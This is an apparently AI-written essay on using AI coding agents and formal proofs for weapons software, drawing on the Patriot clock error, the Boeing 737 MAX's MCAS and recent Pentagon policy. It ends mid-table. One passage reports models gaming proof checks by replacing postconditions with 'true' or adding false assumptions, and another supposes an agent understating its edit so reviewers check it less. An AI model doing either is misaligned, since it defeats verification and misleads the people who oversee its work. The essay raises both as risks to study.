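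Wei and colleagues built FORGE, a system in which Claude Opus 4.8 writes small controllers in a restricted form of Java. Other programs translate the Java into mathematical models, and three verifiers check the models. If a check fails, Claude receives a description of the problem and edits the code.

They tried three controllers: one for a ground robot, one that overrides an underwater vehicle's operator to avoid collisions, and one for a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The programs were 221 to 618 lines long. All 15 runs, five for each controller, passed every check within three rounds. In a separate experiment, none of 30 first attempts passed. When Claude received only the errors from compiling and translating the code, all 15 runs ended with a program that failed at least one verifier.

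The feedback clearly helped. The 30 failures do not mean that Claude wrote 30 dangerous controllers, since eleven of the programs did not compile and all ten programs for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word. In another experiment, a verifier flagged a final state with nothing left to do, which was harmless in the Java program.

The verifiers showed, among other things, that the controllers could not get stuck. But FORGE generates some of its contracts from the Java code, so if Claude wrote code that turned the robot 3 centimetres from an obstacle instead of 30, the same wrong number could appear in the contract. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements check can find missing code but not incorrect code. They also have not proved that the translated models behave exactly like the Java code.

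### AI-written specifications

Some specifications are so weak that any program meets them. An early version of FORGE generated conditions that consisted only of the word "true". The verifiers accepted them, so the first attempt would have counted as a success. Wei and colleagues strengthened the conditions and added a check for empty ones.

Models can also weaken the specification themselves. Bursuc and colleagues found attempts to replace a postcondition with "true" or to add a false assumption, from which any statement follows. Their software blocked these methods. They then inspected random samples of the successful solutions by hand. In roughly a quarter, the model had proved something other than what the benchmark's designers intended, because the specification was too weak (about 9 per cent) or an AI system had translated it badly from another language (another 15 per cent).

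A more detailed specification can still miss an important condition. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes a short C routine that adds two numbers from a list and stores the sum. A language model wrote a contract that required only that the routine return 0 or −1, its codes for success and failure. The verifier reported a full proof, although a routine that stored the wrong sum would also have met this contract.

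Another AI tool wrote a stricter contract, which the verifier also proved in full. But the contract did not require the sum to be stored separately from the list. If the numbers are 3 and 5 and the caller stores the sum where the 5 is, the routine first overwrites the 5 with 3, then adds 3 and 3 to get 6 instead of 8.

Zhou and colleagues built a tool that analyses which areas of memory might overlap before a language model writes the contract. In results from October 2026, it produced correct memory conditions for 78 of 84 functions from real C programs and 49 of 51 academic examples. These results do not measure whether the rest of each contract describes what the function is meant to do.

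Aerospace requirements usually start as ordinary sentences. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could turn such sentences into formal properties. It used nine components published by Lockheed Martin as test problems, including a guidance algorithm and a monitor for three redundant sensors. The components had 41 to 251 lines of code each and 58 requirements in total.

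For 46 of the 58 requirements, Claude's properties were logically equivalent to ones that specialists had written by hand. In one of the other 12, Claude followed the requirements document, which was partly wrong about how the software compared the three sensors. In another, Claude left out the specialists' assumption that an aircraft's weight is greater than zero, because the document did not mention it.

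The researchers then used a verifier that covers all inputs for a limited number of program steps. It reached a result for only 27 of the 58 properties, the same number as NASA's existing tool, and mostly ran out of time on the others.

It did find an error that NASA's tool had missed. The sensor monitor was supposed to select the middle of three values by choosing the one closest to their average. If one value was enormous, rounding made the other two look equally far from the average, and the software could choose the wrong one. NASA's tool had treated the numbers as exact fractions, so its calculations had no rounding error.

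People also make mistakes in specifications. Wang and colleagues found that the specialists had wrongly connected part of one property to a constant zero, so their check would have ignored some inputs above 50.

### A specification for the Patriot's clock

Suppose the Patriot's programmers had tried to prove that the clock error would never make the radar lose a Scud. With the fault that disabled the battery at Dhahran, the time error grew by about 0.00343 seconds per hour of running. For a target flying at 2,000 metres per second, the shift of the range gate in metres is:

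shift = 0.00343 × 2,000 × hours = 6.86 × hours

The radar lost its target when the shift reached about 137 metres, so the specification should require the shift to stay below that. The software meets this requirement for 19 hours and 58 minutes.

Army officials assumed that crews did not run the system continuously for eight hours or more. Programmers who shared that assumption might have written:

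precondition: the system has run for at most 8 hours, and the target flies at 2,000 metres per second or less

postcondition: the shift is less than 137 metres

The proof takes one line, because 6.86 × 8 is about 55. It would be correct and a checker would accept it, but it would not apply to the battery at Dhahran, which had run for over 100 hours.

The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions. The two speeds both come from GAO's report on the failure.

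| Longest run assumed | Highest target speed assumed | Largest shift | Does the proof succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2,000 m/s | 55 m | Yes |
| 19 hours | 2,000 m/s | 130 m | Yes |
| 20 hours | 2,000 m/s | 137.2 m | No |
| 20 hours | 1,680 m/s | 115 m | Yes |
| 100 hours | 2,000 m/s | 686 m | No |
| Any length, with the stored value of 0.1 treated as exact | 2,000 m/s | 0 m | Yes |

The last row shows the same mistake as the sensor example. If the programmers had described the computer's arithmetic as exact, they could have proved that the radar would work forever.

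Even the eight-hour proof would have been useful, because its precondition would have included a limit in hours, which the Army's warning to crews lacked. The software could also check the running time and prompt the crew to restart.

Proof therefore moves human judgement from the code to the specification. If the specification had covered 100 hours, the proof would have failed until the programmers had corrected every missed clock conversion, and nobody would have had to search the program for them by eye. But someone would still have had to decide how long crews would run the system, how fast the targets would fly and how much error the radar could tolerate, none of which can be read from the code. The engineers of Ariane 5 could have got such a decision wrong by proving their guidance software correct for the flight path of Ariane 4.

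### Could AI-written code with proofs be safer than human code?

Most control software has tests and reviews but no complete proof of correctness. If AI made proofs easy enough to produce for wide use, AI-written code could plausibly be safer than the human-written code it replaced.

An agent can pass a test by writing a special case for it, but this doesn't work when a proof has to cover every input. Repeated attempts are also less of a problem, because a sound checker rejects every faulty proof. A programme can therefore run many agents at once and keep any proof the checker accepts.

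Proofs would also help when software is updated often, because each version has only a short operating record. An agent could try overnight to prove each edited version correct. If the proof succeeded, the new version would have the same guarantee as the old one for the properties in the specification.

People can write proved software too, as seL4's developers did, so the safety comes from the proof, and AI's contribution is to reduce the work required. How much work it can save on a real weapon is unknown. The FORGE controllers had a few hundred lines of code, and no public result shows AI proving a complete missile autopilot correct. No experiment described here compared how often proved AI-written code and ordinary human-written code fail in service.

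The case for AI is already fairly strong for small routines with clear requirements. Unit conversions, clock arithmetic and range checks are easy to specify, and errors in them have destroyed a rocket and disabled an air-defence battery. A stable autopilot is harder to specify because its behaviour depends on the air, the motors and the weight of the missile as well as the code. An agent could prove that the averaging filter returns the correct average even though the delay makes the missile tumble.

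The argument also fails if the same AI writes the code and the specification without supervision, because one misunderstanding can appear in both. A weapons programme should keep the approved specification in a file that the coding agent cannot change. Reviewers could test the specification by trying to write a useless program that meets it. For example, if a steering routine that always returns zero passes, the specification is too weak. Another AI system could help search for such programs.

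This review can be much shorter than reading all the code, but it isn't always. Fisher and colleagues note that a correct compiler is easy to describe, because the translated program must behave like the original, but they found no similarly short description of a correct kernel.

### What stays outside the proof

A proof about source code usually assumes that the compiler translates it correctly. seL4's developers removed this assumption for one type of processor by extending their proof to the machine code. Another solution is to use CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. After six years of processor time, the researchers had found no errors in CompCert's central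 stages that produced wrong code, although they had found such errors in the other compilers.

The hardware can also fail, although HACMS assumed that it worked correctly. A design fault in a chip, or radiation that changes a value in memory, can make a proved program give the wrong answer.

A proof that a command is correct does not show that it arrives in time, so timing needs separate evidence. Researchers have calculated upper limits on how long seL4's own operations take. A missile programme would need similar limits for its autopilot on the processor it uses, and would still need to check those limits in simulations with the real flight computer.

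The proof doesn't cover the sensors either. The averaging filter's contract assumes readings between −1,000 and 1,000. Software can reject a reading of 5,000 from a broken seeker. But a reading of 400 when the true value is 40 satisfies the precondition, so the proved software will use it to steer.

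## The pressure for speed: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Pentagon since 2025

Proofs, reviews and simulations take time, and the people who want a machine in service have reasons to shorten them. In one well-documented case, Boeing changed the control software on its 737 MAX airliner without updating the software's safety analysis. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

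Since 2025 the Pentagon has also been trying to field software faster, including AI. It has a better reason to hurry than Boeing had, because an enemy can change its weapons and tactics during a war.

### How MCAS gained power over the tail

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled close to a stall, when the wings lose lift. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The first version could turn it by at most 0.6 degrees, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. That version worked only at high speed, and only when both the G-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and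 the oncoming air) were high.

In March 2016, after test pilots had found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. A tail surface produces less force at low speed, so it has to turn further for the same effect. But one activation could now move the tail four times as far as before.

The new version could also act on a false angle reading alone. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS would push the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it. On the Lion Air flight, it activated more than 20 times.

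Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for a military aircraft, the KC-46 refuelling tanker.

| Feature | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One |
| Activations | Once | Repeated |
| How pilots stop it | Pull back on the stick | Carry out an emergency procedure |

Boeing engineers noticed some of the danger. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot found that MCAS worked against his attempts to adjust the tail. When an engineer asked about faulty readings, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. At a meeting on 22 June, the team decided that a false reading did not justify a redesign. According to the meeting notes, the changes the team agreed to make were "minimal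 / low collateral damage" and needed no more flight tests.

Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected the crew to handle repeated activations with well-known procedures. Its analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. American accident investigators found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to MCAS and the other alarms from a faulty sensor at the same time. The four-second response time was an unchecked assumption about the conditions of use, like the eight hours that Army officials assumed for the Patriot.

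### Who did not know about the change

The two leaders of the MAX programme approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. Just over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to ask if Boeing could remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

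The programme's chief engineer told the committee's staff that a change to MCAS would require updated certification plans. But an international panel of regulators found that some of the safety documents, including those plans and a preliminary safety assessment, did not describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

In its defence, Boeing says it told the FAA about the expanded MCAS many times and that FAA staff saw it working during test flights. The transport department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff did know about the change, but that Boeing had not submitted documents detailing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training, who had to judge whether the change was safe, "told us they were unaware of the revision to MCAS",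 in the inspector general's words, quoted by Courthouse News.

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of its 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. It had kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but gave up that right for both in the last months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017. In January it rejected a draft of one analysis because of errors and let Boeing approve the corrected version.

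The FAA also depended on the manufacturer to identify which changes were significant. According to the inspector general's final report, quoted in The Columbian, the FAA had not focused on MCAS because Boeing had not called it significant. The international panel thought that FAA engineers would probably have demanded a separate technical paper on MCAS if they had known the details. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The MAX's certification file contained 88 of these papers, none about MCAS.

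A coding agent's summary of its own edit could mislead reviewers in the same way. If an agent describes a change as a small adjustment to an existing filter, and the configuration control board uses that description to decide how much analysis to require, the agent has in effect chosen how thoroughly its own work is checked. The board needs someone else to compare the old and new limits on what the software can do to the machine, which for MCAS would have meant comparing two numbers.

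### How the pressure worked

In its announcement of the report, the House Transportation Committee (2020) blamed competition with Airbus's A320neo for Boeing's extensive efforts to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line.

The clearest evidence about MCAS is from 2013, when Boeing employees worried that presenting it as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system, a description that was technically accurate. Boeing has pointed out that the team decided to keep the name. The programme also aimed to let pilots of the previous 737 fly the new one without simulator training, and managers feared that MCAS, among other features, could endanger that goal.

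These documents show Boeing avoiding scrutiny and training costs, but not anyone skipping the updated safety assessment to meet a deadline. Boeing had 343 days between approving the redesign and receiving the FAA's certificate, which was probably enough time to update the assessment. The pressure seems mainly to have made people reluctant to describe MCAS as new or important, and it then received little attention in the formal process.

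A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A weapons programme could likewise complete every required step and still miss a dangerous change if its reviewers work from documents that describe an earlier version of the software.

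The pressure continued after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee found that while the FAA was recertifying the MAX, Boeing inappropriately influenced the simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure.

Good Morning America quotes another remark from the House report, attributed to a Boeing general manager: "The military is not a profit-making organization." He was talking about the factory, where a colleague wanted to halt production, not about MCAS. Armed forces don't face pressure to make a profit, but they do have deadlines.

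### The military case for fast updates

Unlike an airliner, whose flying conditions change little from year to year, an air-defence system faces an opponent who studies it. From late 2023, American warships in the Red Sea had to shoot down drones and the first anti-ship ballistic missiles fired in combat. The Navy used recordings of these engagements to adjust its radars and tactics. In 2025, Russia altered the ballistic missiles it was firing at Ukraine so that they manoeuvred late in flight, which made them harder for Patriot to intercept. Ukraine reportedly shares interception data with the Pentagon and Patriot's manufacturers, who use it to improve the software.

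In such a war, old software becomes less effective even if nobody changes it. As with Ariane 5, the software meets conditions it wasn't designed for, but here an opponent creates them on purpose. A commander who refuses an update because the old version has a long record is relying on evidence that may no longer apply. People under the missiles bear the risk of the delay, and at Dhahran the corrected Patriot software arrived the day after the Scud hit.

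How much checking an update needs depends on what it changes. If engineers have tested a radar's detection threshold at every setting between 10 and 20, a crew could move it from 14 to 12 within minutes, and the existing tests would still cover it. A new way of predicting a manoeuvring missile's path changes the control software, so it needs regression tests and simulations with the real computer. Those can still be quick, since ten test benches could finish the set of short flights described earlier in about two days.

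A tested range would also have helped with MCAS. If Boeing had recorded that its safety analysis covered movements of up to 0.6 degrees, a simple program could have rejected a limit of 2.5 degrees until someone repeated the analysis.

GAO has argued that better testing would speed up weapons deliveries. Its December 2025 report compared the Pentagon's test policies with those of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, these companies' practices include involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and collecting users' opinions throughout. GAO found some of these practices in the Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases, but little of them in the rules for the large programmes that take most of the weapons budget. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly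 agreed with five and rejected one.

This is plausible because faults found late are slow to fix. Before anyone writes the clock routine, a tester who joins at the start can ask how long crews will leave the radar running. If the question comes up only after the software is in the field, a fix may require a new release and another round of tests.

### The Pentagon's course since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 94 staff to 46. Congress created the office in 1983 to give lawmakers and the defence secretary an independent view of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, while the office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports on the results. Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions, some of which the law did not require,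 and that they slowed the delivery of weapons.

Some of that work may well have been redundant, and the cut left the services' own tests in place. But with half the staff, the office must either assign each person twice as many programmes or oversee fewer of them. The office is valuable because it is independent of the people who buy the weapon. The FAA's certification staff lost their independence when they handed the MCAS analyses to Boeing.

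In January 2026 the Pentagon announced in a memo that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components" (quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). In a speech at SpaceX the same month, Hegseth said it was unacceptable for staffing and committee cycles to take months and years. He said military AI would be a race in which the risks to national security "of moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

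Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth was talking about military AI in general, so his remark does not exempt guidance code from MIL-STD-882E. But it does give programme managers reason to expect support if they choose the earlier date when a safety engineer asks for more time.

The Pentagon already has a fast route for software programmes, the Software Acquisition Pathway, designed for frequent releases. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the pathway's planning documents. They found that the pathway supports repeated delivery and testing, but that instructions on matters such as tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it and watching for declining performance were weak or scattered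 across supplementary guidance. Each programme office has to find and interpret these instructions for itself, and an office in a hurry could easily miss some.

### What GAO found in ten AI projects

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. GAO surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 projects that use AI for purposes such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. The principles come from a 2021 memo whose six tenets stress oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo was not a binding instruction, though people building AI tools understood it to be important.

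KJZZ reports three of the survey's results:

| Officials' answer | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets | 4 |
| The official did not know whether monitoring would continue after fielding | 3 |

The six projects that reported risks are not necessarily the worst, because a team that looks for risks should find some. The four that reported none may have looked less carefully. The four projects whose requirements did not match the tenets are more worrying. Testers check a system against its requirements, so a project whose requirements omit monitoring or human oversight can pass every test without either.

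The three who did not know about monitoring may have been working on projects that were still early in development, as some were. But monitoring is hard to add late. In the Gulf War, the Patriot had no built-in recorder and American commanders did not attach portable ones, so they could not see the clock error grow.

Most of the ten selected projects had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, but ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the other 300. The survey covered weapons and tools that contain AI. It did not measure how well programmes check the code for an ordinary missile autopilot when a coding agent writes it.

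GAO's findings about staffing are firmer because they rest on counts. The division responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to share solutions between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap.

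The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and to give the council a formal charter, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was being restructured. In September, three Democratic senators wrote that recent events suggested the department was putting rapid adoption ahead of governance.

### When a faulty weapon costs more than a late one

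Supporters of speed argue that a rival who skips checks gains time. Lavelle, a US Navy officer who founded a software team, makes a version of this argument in *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI* (2025). He writes that the American military adopted modern software methods 15 years late but avoided serious consequences because it had just won the Cold War. He expects a similar delay with AI to hurt the military far more against China.

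The time gained can be large. Suppose two countries each update their air defences four times a year, and one spends four weeks longer checking each update. That country will be a version behind for 16 weeks, or 31 per cent of the time. If its checks take only two days longer, it will be behind for about 2 per cent of the time.

Whether the time is worth having depends on what the faster side installs. Consider a battery that faces ten missiles a week. The old software stops five of them, a sound new version would stop eight, and a faulty new version would stop none. Suppose the new version has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault, which would take four weeks to find and fix in the field, and that two weeks of checks would catch it. In missiles that get through:

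cost of waiting = 2 weeks × (8 − 5) = 6

cost of skipping the checks = 0.1 × 4 weeks × 8 = 3.2

Here the commander should install the update at once. The answer changes if the numbers do.

| Situation | Cost of waiting | Cost of skipping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 | 3.2 | Skip the checks |
| Old software still stops seven of ten | 2 | 3.2 | Wait |
| Fault takes ten weeks to find | 6 | 8 | Wait |
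| Chance of a fault is 30 per cent | 6 | 9.6 | Wait |
| Checks take two days | 0.9 | 3.2 | Wait |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation is crude. Real checks miss some faults, which makes waiting for them less valuable. If these checks caught only half the faults, skipping them would let through 1.6 more missiles instead of 3.2, though checks that took two days would still be worth doing. But the calculation also understates the value of checking, because it counts only missiles that get through. An interceptor that turns back towards its crew, or a battery that fires at a friendly airliner, could do more harm than the old software would.

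Hegseth's claim about moving too slowly is therefore true only in some situations. It is most convincing during a war, for a system that is already failing, when crews can quickly notice a bad update and return to the old version. In peacetime, a two-week delay for testing does no harm unless a war starts during it. A fault may also stay hidden until the first battle, and every battery with the same software would have it.

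The argument is stronger for cheap drones. If a bad software release makes a few hundred of them crash in an empty field, the army loses some money and learns something. It can reasonably accept more faults in these drones than in an air-defence missile, as long as they carry no weapons and stay away from people.

Boeing's race with Airbus shows that a system delivered quickly can still be taken out of use. The MAX entered service in May 2017, and regulators around the world grounded it in March 2019. It was still grounded when the House committee published its report 18 months later. An army at war may have no regulator to ground its weapons, but crews may switch off a system they no longer trust.

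The United States also doesn't have to copy a rival's shortcuts to compete with it. If China fields unchecked guidance software, some of its missiles may be better and some may fail, but the United States would gain nothing by accepting the same failures in its own. It would do better to shorten its checks without weakening them, by buying more test benches, automating regression tests and having testers ready when the code is finished. The National Academies committee gave similar general advice, to rely where possible on automatically verified evidence instead of documents that people check by hand.

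### Fast outside safety-critical code, slow inside it

Lavelle proposes that programmes begin with software that cannot directly cause an accident. He argues that every major weapon has problems with supplies, training or the analysis of past missions that AI-written software could help solve. For example, a fighter programme that cannot quickly change its flight controls can still build a tool that predicts which parts will fail.

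Lavelle's own example is a planning tool for the crews of P-8 aircraft, which hunt submarines. An aviator asked for it at 9:04 one morning, and by 12:40 pm Lavelle had sent a working program of over 5,000 lines, all written by AI models. He wrote 30 tests of the whole program before he trusted its calculations. For handwritten code, he would have expected to need five. Testing therefore took up part of the time saved on coding, but he considers learning such habits on low-risk software one of the main benefits. He expects future models to rewrite safety-critical systems, and doubts that offices without this experience will be able to use those models safely.

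For software on board the weapon, he recommends an isolated area that can read live data from the other systems but cannot write to them. Engineers could try new programs there every day, and useful ones would then go through the normal approval process. Each new program would also need its own processor, or a guaranteed limit on how much of a shared one it can use, because even a read-only program can delay the autopilot by using too much computing time.

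The proposal gets most of the benefit of AI at little risk, but it depends on drawing the boundary correctly. A tool that predicts failing parts can become dangerous if mechanics use it to decide which inspections to skip. MIL-STD-882E requires some safety work even for software that only informs a decision, if a wrong decision could kill someone. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an existing function, but after the crashes the FAA's acting head told Congress that it seemed safety-critical to him. Someone outside the development team should therefore decide which side of the boundary a program is on, and decide again whenever its users or powers change.

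The boundary also does not help with the most urgent updates, because software that predicts a manoeuvring missile's path is inside it, and a crew under attack cannot wait for a process designed for peacetime. A programme can prepare before a war by testing wide ranges of settings, keeping simulators ready for new recordings, and leaving the previous version on the launcher so the crew can go back to it. It can also decide in advance which official may release an update with some checks unfinished, and which checks nobody may skip, such as the one that stops an interceptor from turning towards its own launcher.

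## The US defence instruction of September 2026 on AI-written code

DoW Instruction 8430.01, the US Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), requires a person to review and approve every AI-generated change to a security- or safety-critical function. Since 8 September 2026, American weapons programmes have needed a formal exception to skip this check. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved the instruction on 31 August.

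The instruction applies to most of the department's software, including code embedded in weapons. It also encourages programmes to use AI and deliver software faster. Harper (2026) noted in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that personnel could be held responsible if AI-written code fails. But the instruction leaves so many decisions to each programme that one could comply with it and still field a dangerous change that another could have used it to stop.

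### What paragraph 3.6 requires

Paragraph 3.6 contains most of the rules on AI-written code. It classes such code as "unverified input", so programmers may not assume it is correct. They and their teams remain "fully accountable" for any code they generate or modify with AI.

Code that an AI suggests or generates must go through the "same or similar" rigorous review and security testing as handwritten code. The requirement also covers automated tests, so if a coding agent writes a filter and its tests, somebody has to review both. Reviewers must look for safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs, among other things, before the code enters the programme's codebase.

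The instruction also requires human approval, but only for changes to security- or safety-critical functions. For other changes, each part of the department can decide, based on risk, how much a person has to check.

Programmes must also record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. This goes further than the Pentagon's call for coding tools, which described a way to trace AI-written code as desirable. The AI tools that programmes use need the department's approval and must allow officials to audit their use. Suppliers must guarantee that they will not share government data or prompts, or use them to train outside models.

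### What the instruction leaves open

The instruction does not specify who may approve a change, so the approver could be a government safety official or the programmer who asked the agent for the change. It generally favours delegating decisions "to the lowest practical level". It requires independence for some cyber tests and for the reports of the Pentagon's operational test office, but not for code reviewers.

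The instruction also doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. An approver could read the changed lines for two minutes or spend a week tracing their effects on the rest of the missile, and either would count as human review.

"Same or similar" could mean that AI-written code goes through the same procedure as handwritten code, or that the review must keep faults out equally well. The difference matters when agents increase the number of changes, because a team can follow the same procedure while spending less time on each change. The wording also allows a programme that reviews its handwritten code badly to review its AI-written code just as badly.

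The instruction's glossary doesn't define "safety-critical", and its list of references omits MIL-STD-882E. A programme that read that standard narrowly and counted a missed interception as poor performance rather than a safety failure could decide that its tracking software doesn't need human approval.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out such details. The instruction covers office software as well as missiles, and no single review procedure would suit both. It leaves system-safety policy to another part of the Pentagon, and programmes must still follow the safety standards in their contracts. But it could have referred weapons programmes to MIL-STD-882E for a definition, and included a sentence barring people from approving changes they had requested.

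### Prototypes, exceptions and automated evidence

The instruction exempts software that the Pentagon funds as research or as prototypes, until the software enters acquisition or operational use. This lets researchers experiment without much paperwork. But by the time a prototype autopilot becomes a real programme, AI agents may have written thousands of lines of its code, and this instruction did not require anyone to review those lines or record which models wrote them. The rules then apply, but the instruction doesn't specify whether the programme has to review the existing code. A careful programme would treat the whole prototype as one large, unreviewed change.

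Parts of the department can also request an exception through an online portal and propose a different approach. The instruction contains no criteria for granting exceptions, and it does not rule them out for the human-approval requirement. The portal may have stricter conditions.

The instruction calls for tests to be automated as far as practical and run continuously instead of only at the end. Operational testers must accept validated automated results if these have "sufficient operational fidelity". These rules should help programmes find faults early, as GAO has recommended. But the instruction doesn't define sufficient fidelity, and an automated simulation that restarts the system before each run would miss a clock error that grows over days.

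The instruction also makes reuse the default. Programmes should share components, and officials should accept existing security evidence without repeating the assessments. Ariane 5's guidance software was a reused component with a good record, but it failed on the rocket's first flight. Shared evidence must list the remaining risks. That list would help a new user only if the original team had written down its assumptions about speed, running time or the size of the numbers.

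### Directive 3000.09 and changes to fielded weapons

The Department of Defense's older *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoD Directive 3000.09, 2023) has more specific rules about changing a weapon already in service. Changes made after the weapon's first operational tests need further verification, validation and testing "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded". Regression tests serve this purpose, although the term doesn't appear in the directive.

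The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack targets that an operator has selected. Programmes must use simulations and other automated tools where feasible, and look for any new "operating state" created by a change. They must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings or use that call for more tests. The Patriot's use changed in this way when its crews began to run it for days instead of hours. Programmes must also follow MIL-STD-882E.

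Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks don't need these approvals if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects. This exemption probably covers many interceptors. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the approvals in an urgent case. Neither the exemption nor the waiver applies to the rules on testing changes.

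Under the directive, fast updates are part of safety. Before the senior officials approve a weapon for fielding, they must verify that tests have shown programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

Testing is the weak point. Changes need only "appropriate" tests, and the office that directs some of them has lost about half its staff. It is also unclear which edition is in force. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises lawmakers, dated the latest update to January 2023. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered a new edition within 90 days. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still calling for an update in late July. The 90 days ended in early September, but no new edition appears to be public.

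### The code.mil playbook and JSP 936

The Pentagon also publishes guides, called plays, for its software teams on code.mil. Parts of them are much stricter than the instruction. According to the Department of Defense's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, generative AI may help people review logs or documents for weapons and other safety-critical software, but should not write that software's executable logic. A programme that followed this advice would not let an agent edit an interceptor's clock routine.

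The play is undated, and a note beside this passage describes it as a draft. It appears to be older than the instruction, which allows AI-written changes to safety-critical code if a person approves them. A programme manager who had to choose between the two would presumably follow the instruction, because it is official policy.

Another play, the Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, answers some of the questions about approval. It says that approval should follow the government's chain of oversight rather than simply go to the nearest available technical reviewer, and that each programme should specify which approvals must come from government staff instead of contractors.

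The play also defines six levels of autonomy, which a team sets separately for each task:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Give advice |
| 1 | Draft code that a person copies into the program |
| 2 | Propose an edit and a test plan |
| 3 | Run commands in a restricted environment |
| 4 | Submit a change but not merge it |
| 5 | Merge and deploy changes itself |

The play recommends against level 5 for most environments. It advises teams that work with data above Impact Level 2, a low security grade, to stay at level 0 or 1 until they have tested their controls. A missile programme would therefore start with an agent that could only give advice or write drafts, though the instruction sets no such limit.

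Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It makes senior officers responsible for how their defence organisations use AI. A British missile team would therefore know whom to ask about a disputed use of AI, although that officer is unlikely to read individual patches.

### One patch in two programmes

Suppose an interceptor's radar computer counts the milliseconds since it started. To find the time between two radar pulses, the program subtracts one count from the other and converts the difference to seconds. An engineer asks a coding agent to tidy the program so that every routine uses seconds. The agent converts each count first and subtracts afterwards:

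old: (second count − first count) ÷ 1,000

new: (second count ÷ 1,000) − (first count ÷ 1,000)

In exact arithmetic, these are equal. But the agent stores each converted time as a 32-bit floating-point number, which holds only about seven significant digits. As the number of seconds grows, fewer digits remain for the fraction. After 100 hours, the times the computer can store are 1/32 of a second apart. It stores a pulse at 360,000.01 seconds as 360,000.000, and one at 360,000.11 seconds as 360,000.125. The computed interval is 0.125 seconds instead of 0.1, which puts the predicted position of a target flying at 2,000 metres per second 50 metres too far along its path.

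Suppose that the range gate extends 40 metres either side of the predicted position.

| Hours since restart | Gap between storable times (seconds) | Largest error in the predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4,096 | 0.5 m |
| 8 | 1/512 | 4 m |
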